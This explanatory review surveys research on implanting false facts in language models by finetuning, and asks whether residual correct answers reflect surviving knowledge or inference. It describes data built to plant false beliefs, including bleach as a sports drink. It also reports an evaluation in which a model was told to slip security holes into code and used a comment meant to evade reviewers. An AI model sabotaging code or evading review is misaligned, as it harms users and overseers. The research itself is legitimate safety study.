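# Residual beliefs after finetuning on false facts: overwritten knowledge or another route to the answer?

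## How false facts are trained into a language model

False-fact finetuning is further training of an already trained language model on text that states something false. Researchers use it to give a model a false belief, then test how widely the model applies that belief. Results can differ between tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The finetuned model used the cube law when it solved physics problems. But when asked to critique a text stating that law, it correctly identified the law as false.

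*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. That model gave the correct answer to a different question, in which the researchers set a description of each law side by side and asked which was more likely to be true.

The source of the correct answer is unclear. The model may still store the inverse square law in a form that the training has made harder to elicit. Or it may have lost the law and inferred from other physics it retains that a cube law cannot be right.

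### Basic terms

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these predictions. Everything the model keeps from training is in the weights, which contain no separate list of facts that someone could edit. Pretraining comes first and uses a vast amount of text. Finetuning is any later round of training, usually much shorter and on narrower material.

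Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, here to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It matters here because a model can use it to derive something it cannot simply recall.

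The false claim that the finetuning teaches is the implanted fact. The true claim that the model knew beforehand is the original fact.

Wang and colleagues define belief loosely as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. This report also uses the word for a consistent tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true, without implying anything about inner experience. Belief in this sense comes in degrees. The gravity model uses the cube law in some situations and not in others, and asking whether it "really" believes the law adds nothing to a list of those situations. Slocum and colleagues measure the degree of belief, which they call belief depth, by testing whether the model applies the implanted fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, whether the fact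 survives challenge, and whether it produces activations that resemble those of ordinary true statements.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The gravity models were made with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many machine-generated documents written as if the false fact were true. Wang and colleagues adapted the procedure from earlier safety research, and Slocum and colleagues refined it.

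The process begins with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false fact is true. In one context, about financial markets, traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching the ratios of the Fibonacci sequence. The context includes a discoverer (an invented Dr. Elena Marconi, in 2018), an analysis of 14 million retail trades, brain scans, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. Such detail makes the claim easier to accept and answers questions that a single false sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or something might preserve it. A universe context can specify which, so that all the documents can agree.

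In Wang and colleagues' version, a language model next extracts a set of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, it lists types of document in which the fact might naturally appear, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each type and writes those documents in full.

In the last step, revision, the model criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the universe context. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision strengthened belief substantially. They corrected this in June 2025, after finding that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. Revision had been making up for the missing context, and with the bug fixed it helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found one round of revision useful, but a second round gave results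 that were no better or slightly worse.

For each implanted fact, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Using a small Claude model to write them cost about $80 per fact. The researchers mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions.

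As a side effect, a model trained on these documents alone starts to mention the implanted fact where it is irrelevant. After training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention Relyvrio when answering a general question about careers in healthcare policy. The same bias appears in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow subject biases activations so strongly that simple tools can recover the subject.

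Slocum and colleagues reduce the effect in two ways. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents, so that half of the training material is unrelated to the implanted fact. They also start every synthetic document with a short fixed tag and mask it, so the model sees the tag but is not trained to predict it. The model can then learn to associate the subject with the tag, which should make it less likely to bring up the subject elsewhere. Without the web documents, the model mentioned the fact more often, and when they left the tag unmasked, the implanted belief was weaker.

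The finetuning itself uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The loss is the number that training pushes down. For a synthetic document made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T it can be written as

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the document's tokens and leaves out the tag's. Each term is large where the model found the next token unlikely. Suppose a synthetic textbook reads "gravity weakens with the cube of the distance". At the word "cube" the unmodified model expects "square", the loss is high, and training shifts probability from one word to the other.

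No term in the training objective measures whether the model can still produce the inverse square law in some other setting, so the loss can fall just as far whether or not the model retains the original fact.

The form of the weight change also doesn't settle whether finetuning overwrites the old knowledge or adds another route to the answer. Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix W, the finetuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The standard rank was 64. Rank 1, the simplest correction possible, did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted the facts strongly after ten. So a very simple change to each matrix can be enough to install a detailed false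 story. A simple change in the right place might also block the recall of a particular fact, so the simplicity of the correction doesn't show that the old knowledge survived.

### Prompting, weight editing and random wrong answers

The easiest way to give a model a false fact is to state it in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a prompted model certainly still has the original fact. This makes it a good baseline for the finetuned models, because it shows how a model behaves when the false fact has not overwritten the original. Prompted models often used the false fact in their work but tended to abandon it when challenged, while models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly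 kept it.

Direct weight editing goes to the opposite extreme and tries to alter the one association that matters. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a recent method of this kind. It treats a matrix inside the network as a lookup table, in which the activation for a subject (the key) retrieves the activation for whatever the model associates with it (the value). To change "the capital of France is Paris" to "the capital of France is Rome", the method

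- searches for a layer that holds the association;
- records the activations there for France, Paris and Rome;
- computes a change Δ to the matrix that makes the key for France retrieve the value for Rome.

To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, it allows only weight changes Δ that have no effect on a large set of reference activations. If K₀ is the matrix of those activations, the condition is ΔK₀ = 0. Slocum and colleagues computed K₀ from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

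This works for capitals but is awkward for a story. Slocum and colleagues had to break each universe context into single sentences with a subject and an object, which came out either too bare or too long. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Identifying it puts so many words before the object that the recorded activations reflect the whole sentence, and the edit attaches to the wrong thing. Edited models often took up one aspect of the implanted fact without the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to weight editing, which was designed for single associations, though they did try giving it many more rewordings of each claim and saw no consistent gain.

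The simplest form of false-fact finetuning uses no documents. The researcher takes a set of questions, picks a wrong answer to each at random, and trains the model to give it. Because the wrong answers are unrelated, a model could do well by learning a narrow habit of answering certain questions wrongly, without learning a rival account of the world to replace the original one. Retraining on other facts has brought original answers back after such training. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) gives the model a rival account, so results from one method may not apply to the other.

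### Four classes of implanted fact

Some false facts are much harder to implant than others. Wang and colleagues sorted their false facts into three classes by plausibility, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth for technical falsehoods that sound right. Two of the class names refer to the knowledge cutoff, which is the date at which a model's training text ends.

| Class | Example of an implanted fact | What it runs up against |
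|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | The uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed | Nothing in the training text |
| Before knowledge cutoff | In August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections | Reports that voters rejected it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

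Slocum and colleagues used 24 facts for their main experiments, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other classes. They sorted the facts by judgement, and the egregious class includes both a claim that cakes bake best at 450°F and a claim that Western intelligence invented the Berlin Wall. They also measured plausibility more directly, as the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false option when choosing between it and the true one. This probability predicted fairly well how firmly training would implant a fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts.

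The model never learned the true version of facts from after its training cutoff, so it has no original knowledge that could survive finetuning, and a correct answer can only be a guess or an inference. Its guesses were often wrong even before finetuning, because the researchers had chosen surprising true events. The evidence about what happens to old knowledge therefore comes from the other three classes of facts.

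The four classes sort false facts by plausibility, but a better property to vary would be how easily a model could work out the true fact from its other knowledge. The egregious class includes false facts about both gravity and the geography of New Zealand (a third main island between the North and the South). A model that had lost the inverse square law might recover it from what it knows about planetary orbits, but it would have far less to reason from if it had lost the number of New Zealand's main islands. A correct answer would therefore mean something different in each case.

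### Why researchers implant false facts

Much of the demand for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) comes from AI safety research. Researchers deliberately give a model a known flaw or unusual property so that they can study it, and call the result a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. SDF is a convenient way to give such a model the beliefs it needs about itself or its situation. Slocum and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers combined SDF with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to build a model with a hidden quirk, which teams of auditors then tried to identify. Other research uses implanted facts to study how learning spreads. For example, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examines how facts taught through SDF affect a model's answers to related questions and its behavior on later tasks.

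False facts can also serve as bait in an evaluation. Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore the below code" comment, then instructed it to slip security holes into its programs. The model sometimes wrote the comment, which in principle would reveal the sabotage, even though it almost always recognised the false account when the researchers showed it alongside the true one. Such bait can work without deep belief, since the model only has to act on the claim at the right moment.

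Unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose particular knowledge permanently, has stricter requirements. Wang and colleagues proposed teaching a model wrong information about dangerous subjects, so that someone who got past its refusals would get instructions that do not work. The true version must then stay inaccessible even to someone trying to extract it, so a model that only usually gives the false version is not enough.

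## Two explanations for a correct answer, and what each predicts

The right remedy for a correct answer depends on which of the two sources it comes from. If the original fact survived the finetuning, the model needs further training against that fact. If the model infers the fact from other information, it needs training against that information.

### The rival explanations

Overwriting means the implanted fact has replaced the original in the weights, so no prompt will lead the model to recall the original. Incomplete erasure means the weights still contain the original fact and finetuning has only made it harder to recall. An alternative inference route lets the model infer the original fact from other facts it has kept, without recalling the original.

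If finetuning overwrote the original fact and the model had no other way to reach it, the model should answer correctly no more often than by guessing. Overwriting can therefore explain reliably correct answers only if the model can also infer the fact. The two explanations to compare are incomplete erasure and overwriting combined with inference.

A correct answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose two models are finetuned on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One might still store the inverse square law, while the other has lost it but remembers the planets' orbital periods and can use them to calculate it. If asked to critique a text that states the cube law, both could reply that gravity follows an inverse square law. Their explanations may also match, because the first model can recall the law and then cite the orbital periods as support, while the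 second can do the calculation and report only the result.

False answers are equally weak evidence of what the weights contain. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* tested a model whose system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. The model had lost no knowledge, yet it scored 100% on all four belief tests that Wang and colleagues had proposed. A model finetuned on 10,000 documents making the same claim scored between 48% and 78%.

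Finetuning may similarly leave both facts in the weights, with the prompt determining which one the model uses. Such context-dependent selection counts as incomplete erasure because the original fact is still there, and in the right context the model may recall it as easily as before. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system prompt described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model no longer went along with the false facts.

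Context can affect activations as well as answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept false facts placed in a marked-off part of the prompt. A measure of falsity taken from the original model's activations was 0.534 for a false fact in that position. In the trained model it fell to 0.013, close to the 0.010 for a true fact. A researcher who measured activations only in that context would find no sign of disagreement, whatever the model does elsewhere.

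Before considering either explanation, a researcher has to rule out luck. A guesser choosing between two options is right half the time, so one correct answer shows very little. Repeating the question hardly helps, because a model that favors one option for no good reason may choose it every time. Testing many independent facts helps, because a guesser would get ten two-option questions all right only about once in a thousand attempts.

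Measuring the chance level is also safer than assuming it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. Their best accuracy was 31.2%, whereas random choice among four options gives 25%. Some of that gap probably comes from picking the best of many runs.

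### When information has left the weights

Deeb and Roger also give an exact criterion for removal. If training has removed the answer to a question, the resulting weights should not depend on what the answer was. They wrote this criterion for unlearning, but it applies to any later training, and false-fact finetuning is one of the methods they tested.

Their example is the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, which was 1948. Suppose that in another history it was founded in 1949 and every document said so. Suppose also that one model is trained in each history, and both then go through the same unlearning process. If the process works, nobody can tell from the finished weights which history a model came from. The weights will still differ because training involves randomness, but the founding year will not predict any of the differences.

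Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the initial training and U the unlearning process. The process removes the information fully if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the weights. If the two years are equally likely at the start, H(Y) is 1 bit. If someone can always extract the right year from the weights, the weights carry the full bit. If the best available extraction method is right three times in four, they carry at least 0.19 bits.

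The criterion ignores how hard the information is to reach, so incomplete erasure fails it however well the training has hidden the fact. Mutual information depends on the whole range of possible histories, so nobody can calculate it from one finished model. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it with an attack, retraining the model on other facts and testing whether it then gets the target facts right. High accuracy means the mutual information must be high, and accuracy near chance means it is probably low.

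False-fact finetuning complicates this criterion, because the false answer can reveal the true one. If a researcher always implants the wrong year out of two, anyone who knows this can infer the right year from the finetuned model, so the weights carry a full bit about Y even if no memory of 1948 survives. With N equally likely answers and a false one picked at random from the rest, the leak is log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits, or 0.42 bits for four options and 0.014 for a hundred. Deeb and Roger's version of wrong-answer training uses a text for every incorrect option, so only the true answer is missing. A model could not ordinarily exploit this leak, since it would need to know how it was trained. But one of the prompts that Slocum and colleagues used tells the model that it has just been finetuned on something false, and a model facing two options could use that to choose the other one.

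Deeb and Roger restrict their criterion to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago without remembering the real one. For a guessable answer, the mutual information would stay above zero as long as the model kept any knowledge bearing on the question, so unlearning could bring it to zero only by destroying that knowledge too. A positive value would then be equally consistent with a stored fact and an inferred one. An arbitrary fact can't be inferred from other knowledge, so once the leak from the false answer is accounted for, any remaining information must come from the original fact.

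Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what else the model knows. A model that remembers that the WHO turned fifty in 1998 can get the founding year by subtraction. Deeb and Roger therefore require that a fact be infeasible to guess even for someone who has all the other facts in the set and the rest of the training data.

Other definitions disagree about whether a model has failed to unlearn a fact if it can still infer it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) compares the unlearned model with one trained on the same data minus the fact, and requires similar uncertainty in both. A model can therefore pass even if it can derive the fact, as long as any well-informed model could. This definition works poorly for false-fact finetuning, because a model that is certain of 1949 fails even if it has lost every trace of 1948. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) is stricter about inference. It treats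 a model's knowledge as a network of linked facts, and counts a fact as unlearned only if an adversary's ability to infer it from that network stays below a set limit.

A definition based on behaviour is easier to apply. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) say in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it probably learned it. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer, and ask it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. The fact counts as encoded if the model answers correctly more than half the time on either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass four differently worded questions, two of which reverse the direction of the fact. They measure encoding with written reasoning switched off, to separate it from inference. If the model fails the encoding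 tasks but knows the fact when allowed to reason, they call the result "inference without encoding", but they acknowledge that their tasks may have missed a stored fact.

In tests of ordinary models, with no false-fact finetuning, stored facts were often hard to recall. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. A finetuned model's failure to produce the original fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact was overwritten.

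### Recovering the law of gravity from the Martian year

The inverse square law is a derivable fact, and a model needs very little to derive it. For a planet in a circular orbit, gravity supplies exactly the force needed to keep it turning. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) sets the two equal for the inverse square law, and the same step works for a force that falls with any power n of the distance:

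k·m / rⁿ = m·v² / r

Here m is the planet's mass, v its speed, r its distance from the Sun, and k a constant for the strength of the Sun's pull. In one period T the planet covers the whole circle, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting this and rearranging gives

T ∝ r^((n+1)/2)

The period therefore grows as r^1.5 under an inverse square law and as r² under an inverse cube law. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524^1.5 = 1.88 Earth years (about 687 days) under the inverse square law and 1.524² = 2.32 Earth years (about 848 days) under the inverse cube law.

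The real figure is 1.88. A finetuned model that remembers it, along with the distance, can solve for the power directly:

n = 2 × ln(1.88) / ln(1.524) − 1 ≈ 2

Nothing in this calculation requires any record of the inverse square law.

Physicists first reached the law in much the same way. After Christiaan Huygens worked out the acceleration of a body moving in a circle, Edmond Halley, Christopher Wren and Robert Hooke could combine his result with Kepler's relation between the planets' periods and distances to infer an inverse square force. According to *Framework Confirmation by Newtonian Abduction* (2018), Newton also argued from the orbits to the law, rather than assuming the law and then checking it planet by planet.

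The comparison assumes circular orbits, which favors the cube law. In the simulations in *Planetary systems with forces other than gravitational forces* (2022), no planetary system formed under inverse cube attraction, and stable systems did not survive a gradual switch to it. The model could therefore also reject the cube law because the planets have regular orbits, which they would not have under that law. Falsifying the Martian year would not affect this argument or the same calculation for Jupiter, whose year would be about 12 Earth years under the inverse square law and about 27 under the cube law.

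Finetuning on the cube law alone may leave most of these premises in place. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, implanting false facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not always shift related beliefs strongly. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs did shift, but so did unrelated ones that should have stayed the same.

A model can have the premises without using them. When Slocum and colleagues confronted finetuned models with outside facts that contradicted an implanted one, the models generally defended the implanted fact.

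### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the question, the training or the fact itself. In the table, "chance" means the accuracy of a model that never learned the fact.

| Test | Incomplete erasure, either type of fact | Overwriting, arbitrary fact | Overwriting with an inference route, derivable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | Correct above chance in at least some wordings | Chance | Mostly wrong, unless the inference is short |
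| Written reasoning | As good or better | Chance | Better, as long as the steps are sound |
| Related facts also falsified | Little change | Chance | Fewer correct answers |
| Retraining on other, independent facts | Original answers return | Chance | Little change, unless the model becomes readier to reason |
| Activations | Original fact registers as true in at least some contexts | No sign of the original fact | Original fact registers as true only after the model combines the premises |

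Arbitrary facts separate the two explanations most cleanly, because any reliable success with them points to incomplete erasure. For derivable facts, the best test is to falsify the related facts as well, but a resulting fall in correct answers could have two causes. The additional false documents are meant to remove the premises the model needs for inference, but they also make the implanted fact part of a more coherent story, which might make a surviving original harder to recover. Implanting the same number of unrelated falsehoods in another copy of the model would help separate these effects. The related facts might also survive their own falsification, and the model could then still infer the answer.

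Retraining is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If retraining a model on some arbitrary facts also brings back other, independent ones, the weights must have still contained them. Failure doesn't show that the facts are gone, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, the earlier training may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some leaves the rest hidden.

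*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated training can sometimes bring back erased knowledge. It offers two possible reasons, both of which imply that the knowledge was never fully gone. Erasure may move the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it, or the erased concept may share features with other concepts, so that training on those pushes the weights back towards their old values.

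A model's activations can favor the original fact even when its answers do not. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses a probe to score true statements and their implanted false counterparts, then divides the difference in average score by the spread of scores on unrelated text. All the finetuned models asserted the false fact, but they differed in how far the true statements still outscored the false ones. Incomplete erasure predicts this preference, but if the fact can be derived from other knowledge, the model might also have inferred it while processing the statement.

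*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) extends the information-theoretic approach to activations. It defines residual knowledge as the information about an answer that a model's activations share before and after unlearning, whereas Deeb and Roger's criterion concerns the weights. A model computes its activations from the weights and the prompt, so if the prompt reveals nothing about the answer, the activations cannot carry more information about it than the weights do. They may well carry less, because a particular prompt may not cause the model to use a stored fact. Finding an arbitrary fact in the activations therefore shows that the weights contain it, but failing to find it does not show that the weights lack it.

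### Where the explanations overlap

Both explanations can be true of the same model. It might have lost one fact and still store another, or it might have a weak memory of the inverse square law and use the planets' periods to confirm it. Results from unlearning suggest that such mixtures are common. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that direct questions recovered unlearned facts at rates well above zero, which suggests that some of the facts had survived. For five of the unlearning methods, questions that required several linked facts succeeded even more often in most of the models tested, as expected if the models were also using inference.

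Written reasoning does not reliably show whether a model derived an answer or recalled it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also improves recall of simple facts that need no derivation, partly because mentioning related facts helps the model retrieve the stored answer. A model that writes about the orbit of Mars before naming the inverse square law may be deriving the law or using related facts to recall it.

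Switching off written reasoning doesn't rule out inference either. A language model produces each token in a forward pass, a single run through all of its layers. Early layers can retrieve one fact and later layers can use it to infer another, without the model writing anything down. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looked for such hidden steps by decoding the people, places and things represented in a model's intermediate activations. Some of these never appeared in the model's answers, and including them revealed many more routes by which the model could reconstruct an unlearned fact.

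The full calculation for Mars is probably too long for one forward pass, but a shorter inference might fit. A model could go straight from Kepler's relation between period and distance to "inverse square", because physics texts mention the two together so often. Whether the model has then inferred the law or recalled it by an unusual path is partly a matter of definition. Calderon and colleagues exclude many-step inference by leaving out written reasoning, but their test would still classify an inference this short as encoding. The distinction stays clear for arbitrary facts, because a model that has lost the WHO's founding year and everything that would reveal it cannot work out 1948 in any number of steps.

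## Evidence from asking in different ways

The easiest way to check whether the original fact survives is to reword the question. Slocum and colleagues did this for all 24 of their false facts, which they implanted one at a time. They compared the unmodified model with versions given the false fact through prompting, AlphaEdit or synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each answer with the true and false accounts and judged which it fit. The score is the share of answers that fit the false account, excluding refusals and answers too vague to judge. Refusals were common for events after the training cutoff. The finetuned model declined to answer 20% of open questions about those events, and the unmodified model declined 50%.

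### Tasks that depend on the implanted fact

Three of the tests measure belief in the fact indirectly. Downstream tasks require the model to use the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Questions about causal implications cover things the fact would affect, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of a quantity linked to the fact by several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

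Prompted and SDF models both used the false facts in these tasks, though in the downstream tasks they did so much less for the egregious facts. AlphaEdit models mostly did not use them. When asked to fix a failing trading algorithm, the SDF model proposed modelling "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", the invented effect from its training documents, and cited the invented Dr. Marconi. The prompted model did the same. The AlphaEdit model listed Fibonacci price levels, a standard trading tool, but nothing else from the story.

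The cube law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This topic is closely related to the orbital facts that refute the cube law, but asking about it was not enough to make the model reject the law.

A high score on these tests does not show that the original fact is gone, since the prompted models scored well too. Low scores on the causal questions are also ambiguous, because the judge had instructions to treat an answer that never mentioned the false account as generally fitting the true one. A model that said nothing about oven temperature could score the same as one that gave the true figure of 350°F.

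### Challenges to the implanted fact

Other tests put the false fact under pressure. Slocum and colleagues began with plain open-ended questions and then made them harder in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model that it had just been through finetuning on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- After the model had given an answer in line with the false fact, the researchers attributed the text to a different model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it.
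- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | Mostly uses the false fact | Mostly fails to use it | Mostly uses the false fact |
| First-principles instruction | Belief falls sharply | Weak | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text | Often rejects the false fact | Weak | Usually keeps it, except for egregious facts |
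| Debate | Often abandons it | Weak | Keeps it for most types of fact |

SDF models kept defending their implanted beliefs when challenged, for example in the debates about the Kansas abortion vote. The opponent argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too thin to bring in a six-week ban at once. The SDF model replied by citing rural turnout and pending court challenges, both from the implanted story, and never conceded that the result was wrong. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was full of contradictions.

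The plausible facts that SDF implanted mostly held up when the model was challenged. The egregious ones held up much less well, especially when the model had to criticise a text.

### Which prompts bring back the original fact

Telling an SDF model in general terms to doubt itself hardly changed its answers, but asking it to find fault with a specific text had a large effect on its answers about the egregious facts. The effect was sometimes larger when the prompt attributed the text to another model rather than to the model under test.

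The side-by-side comparison of the full true and false accounts was a harder test still. For the egregious facts, neither prompting nor SDF produced much support for the false account. But a multiple-choice question with one true and one false option gave about the same results as an open question, so showing the model the true answer is not enough by itself to make it return to the original fact. The longer accounts, or the request to weigh them, seem to matter more.

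Repeating the false fact could also weaken belief in it. Slocum and colleagues added a persuasive system prompt asserting the false fact to a model that SDF had already trained on it. Belief rose slightly for the subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, but fell significantly for the egregious ones. Perhaps arguing for an absurd claim makes the model more likely to scrutinize it.

Evidence placed in the prompt had a stronger effect than any instruction to be sceptical. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the finetuned model's belief in the false one dropped substantially. But for most types of fact, the unmodified model adopted the false account about as readily when the search returned that instead. A correct answer after such a prompt may therefore show only that the model tends to accept information in its prompt.

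A finetuned model would return to the truth first on the egregious false facts for at least two reasons, which tend to go together. Pretraining text repeats basic facts very often, so the model remembers them strongly, and finetuning may not remove that memory. Basic facts are also connected to many others, so the model has more information from which to work them out again. Both reasons apply to the inverse square law.

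Separating the two reasons would require facts with only one of the advantages. The number of New Zealand's main islands is well known but hard to derive. One of the subtle false facts, that the bedrock under Antarctica would rise by 15 metres a year if the ice sheet collapsed, may have only the other advantage. Few texts discuss the true figure, but a model could infer from uplift rates elsewhere that 15 metres a year is far too fast.

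Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with between 1 and 72 billion weights and found that larger models did not recover the original fact more often. On multiple-choice questions and side-by-side comparisons, larger models chose the false fact more often. On either explanation, one might expect the opposite, because larger models generally remember more and reason better. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning, which would hide any advantage in memory or reasoning.

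### Two readings of the gravity case

The gravity model used the cube law to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text. If finetuning only partly erased the model's knowledge of the inverse square law, the difference in context could explain this. Physics problems resemble the synthetic documents, which taught the model to state and apply the cube law. A request to find errors is more like corrections and marked homework, and in that context the model's older association with the inverse square law may be nearly intact.

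Overwriting combined with inference also explains the same behavior. The model can solve a problem using the formula it has without checking it, but finding an error requires comparing the formula with other knowledge, such as the planets' orbital periods.

The model may also just be going along with the critique prompt, which asserts that the text contains a falsehood. In a text about cubic gravity, the law is the obvious candidate. A model could pick it out without remembering the true law or working it out, and then offer "inverse square" as the nearest alternative. One control would be to give the model a text that states the inverse square law and again assert that something in it is false. If the model rejected that law too, the critique test would be measuring compliance with the prompt.

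In the Kansas case, the same prompt did not lead the SDF model to challenge the central claim. It quibbled over whether the six-week ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A detailed story gives the model plenty to criticise besides the false fact, which may be another reason the plausible facts held up better.

### Belief or role-play

A model might also give false answers because it is playing a role. The researcher who ran the honey experiment described earlier argued that existing tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that pretends to believe it.

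The experiment began as a replication of Wang and colleagues' work. The model was trained for three passes on documents saying that honey spoils because of its sugar (the sugar in fact helps preserve it). It was then asked 50 questions on each of the four tests.

| Test | Finetuned honey model | Wang and colleagues, egregious facts (estimated for similar training) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, true answer not offered | 60% | 80% |
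| Multiple choice, true answer offered | 48% | 60% |
| Open questions | 78% | 60% |
| Choosing between the two claims after reasoning | 52% | 45% |

The finetuning had therefore worked about as well as could be expected. In an ablation, the researcher replaced the finetuning with a system prompt. When the prompt only stated the claim, the model did poorly on everything except the multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer. When the researcher added ten examples of a model going along with blatant falsehoods, such as the Pacific being smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the finetuned one on all four tests. The examples seemed to work as an instruction to pretend, and telling the model outright to pretend produced the perfect scores already mentioned. Scores stayed at or near 100% even when the prompt also warned of false finetuning or included the true fact.

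Wang and colleagues used prompting as a baseline for finetuning to beat, while the honey researcher uses it to check the tests. Any test on which a prompted model scores highly can give a false positive.

One reasonable reply, which the researcher largely accepts, is that models usually answer direct questions honestly, and a test that someone can fool on purpose may still work well in ordinary use, as pregnancy tests do. This is less reassuring when people use the tests to develop methods of implanting beliefs, because they will keep whichever methods score well, and a method that teaches a model to pretend to believe something could score very well.

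A similar effect appears in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. The test facts were not in the training data, so nothing in the training called for overwriting their true versions. An answer counted as belief only if it used the false fact without attributing it to the prompt. By this measure, the unmodified model scored 0.09 on simple questions, and training on 10,000 other facts raised the score to 0.86. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model used the false facts nearly as often as models finetuned on those facts, except for events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

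A round of reinforcement learning then penalised answers that credited the prompt. This raised scores further but made them harder to trust, because the training now targeted the measure itself. Models with ordinary SDF still held to the false fact more often than the other models when a user asked whether they were sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

Slocum and colleagues also tested a model instructed to pretend. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They take this as a sign that SDF models are not simply pretending. The honey model, however, kept pretending under a similar warning. The difference might come from the wording or the choice of facts, and a single claim about honey is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

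A harmful claim might make a better test, because a model trained to avoid harm should stop pretending when someone could get hurt. The honey researcher finetuned another model on documents recommending bleach as a sports drink, then asked it questions from users who were about to drink undiluted bleach. The researcher expected the finetuned model to endorse the bleach and the pretending model to refuse. None of the versions endorsed it often, so the test could not distinguish them.

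The researcher's main guess was that the finetuning had been too light for such an outlandish claim. A commenter pointed out that the bleach model also did badly on ordinary open questions, and suspected that some of the documents contradicted themselves. They suggested using a claim that is harmless until someone acts on it in a particular way. For example, researchers could teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

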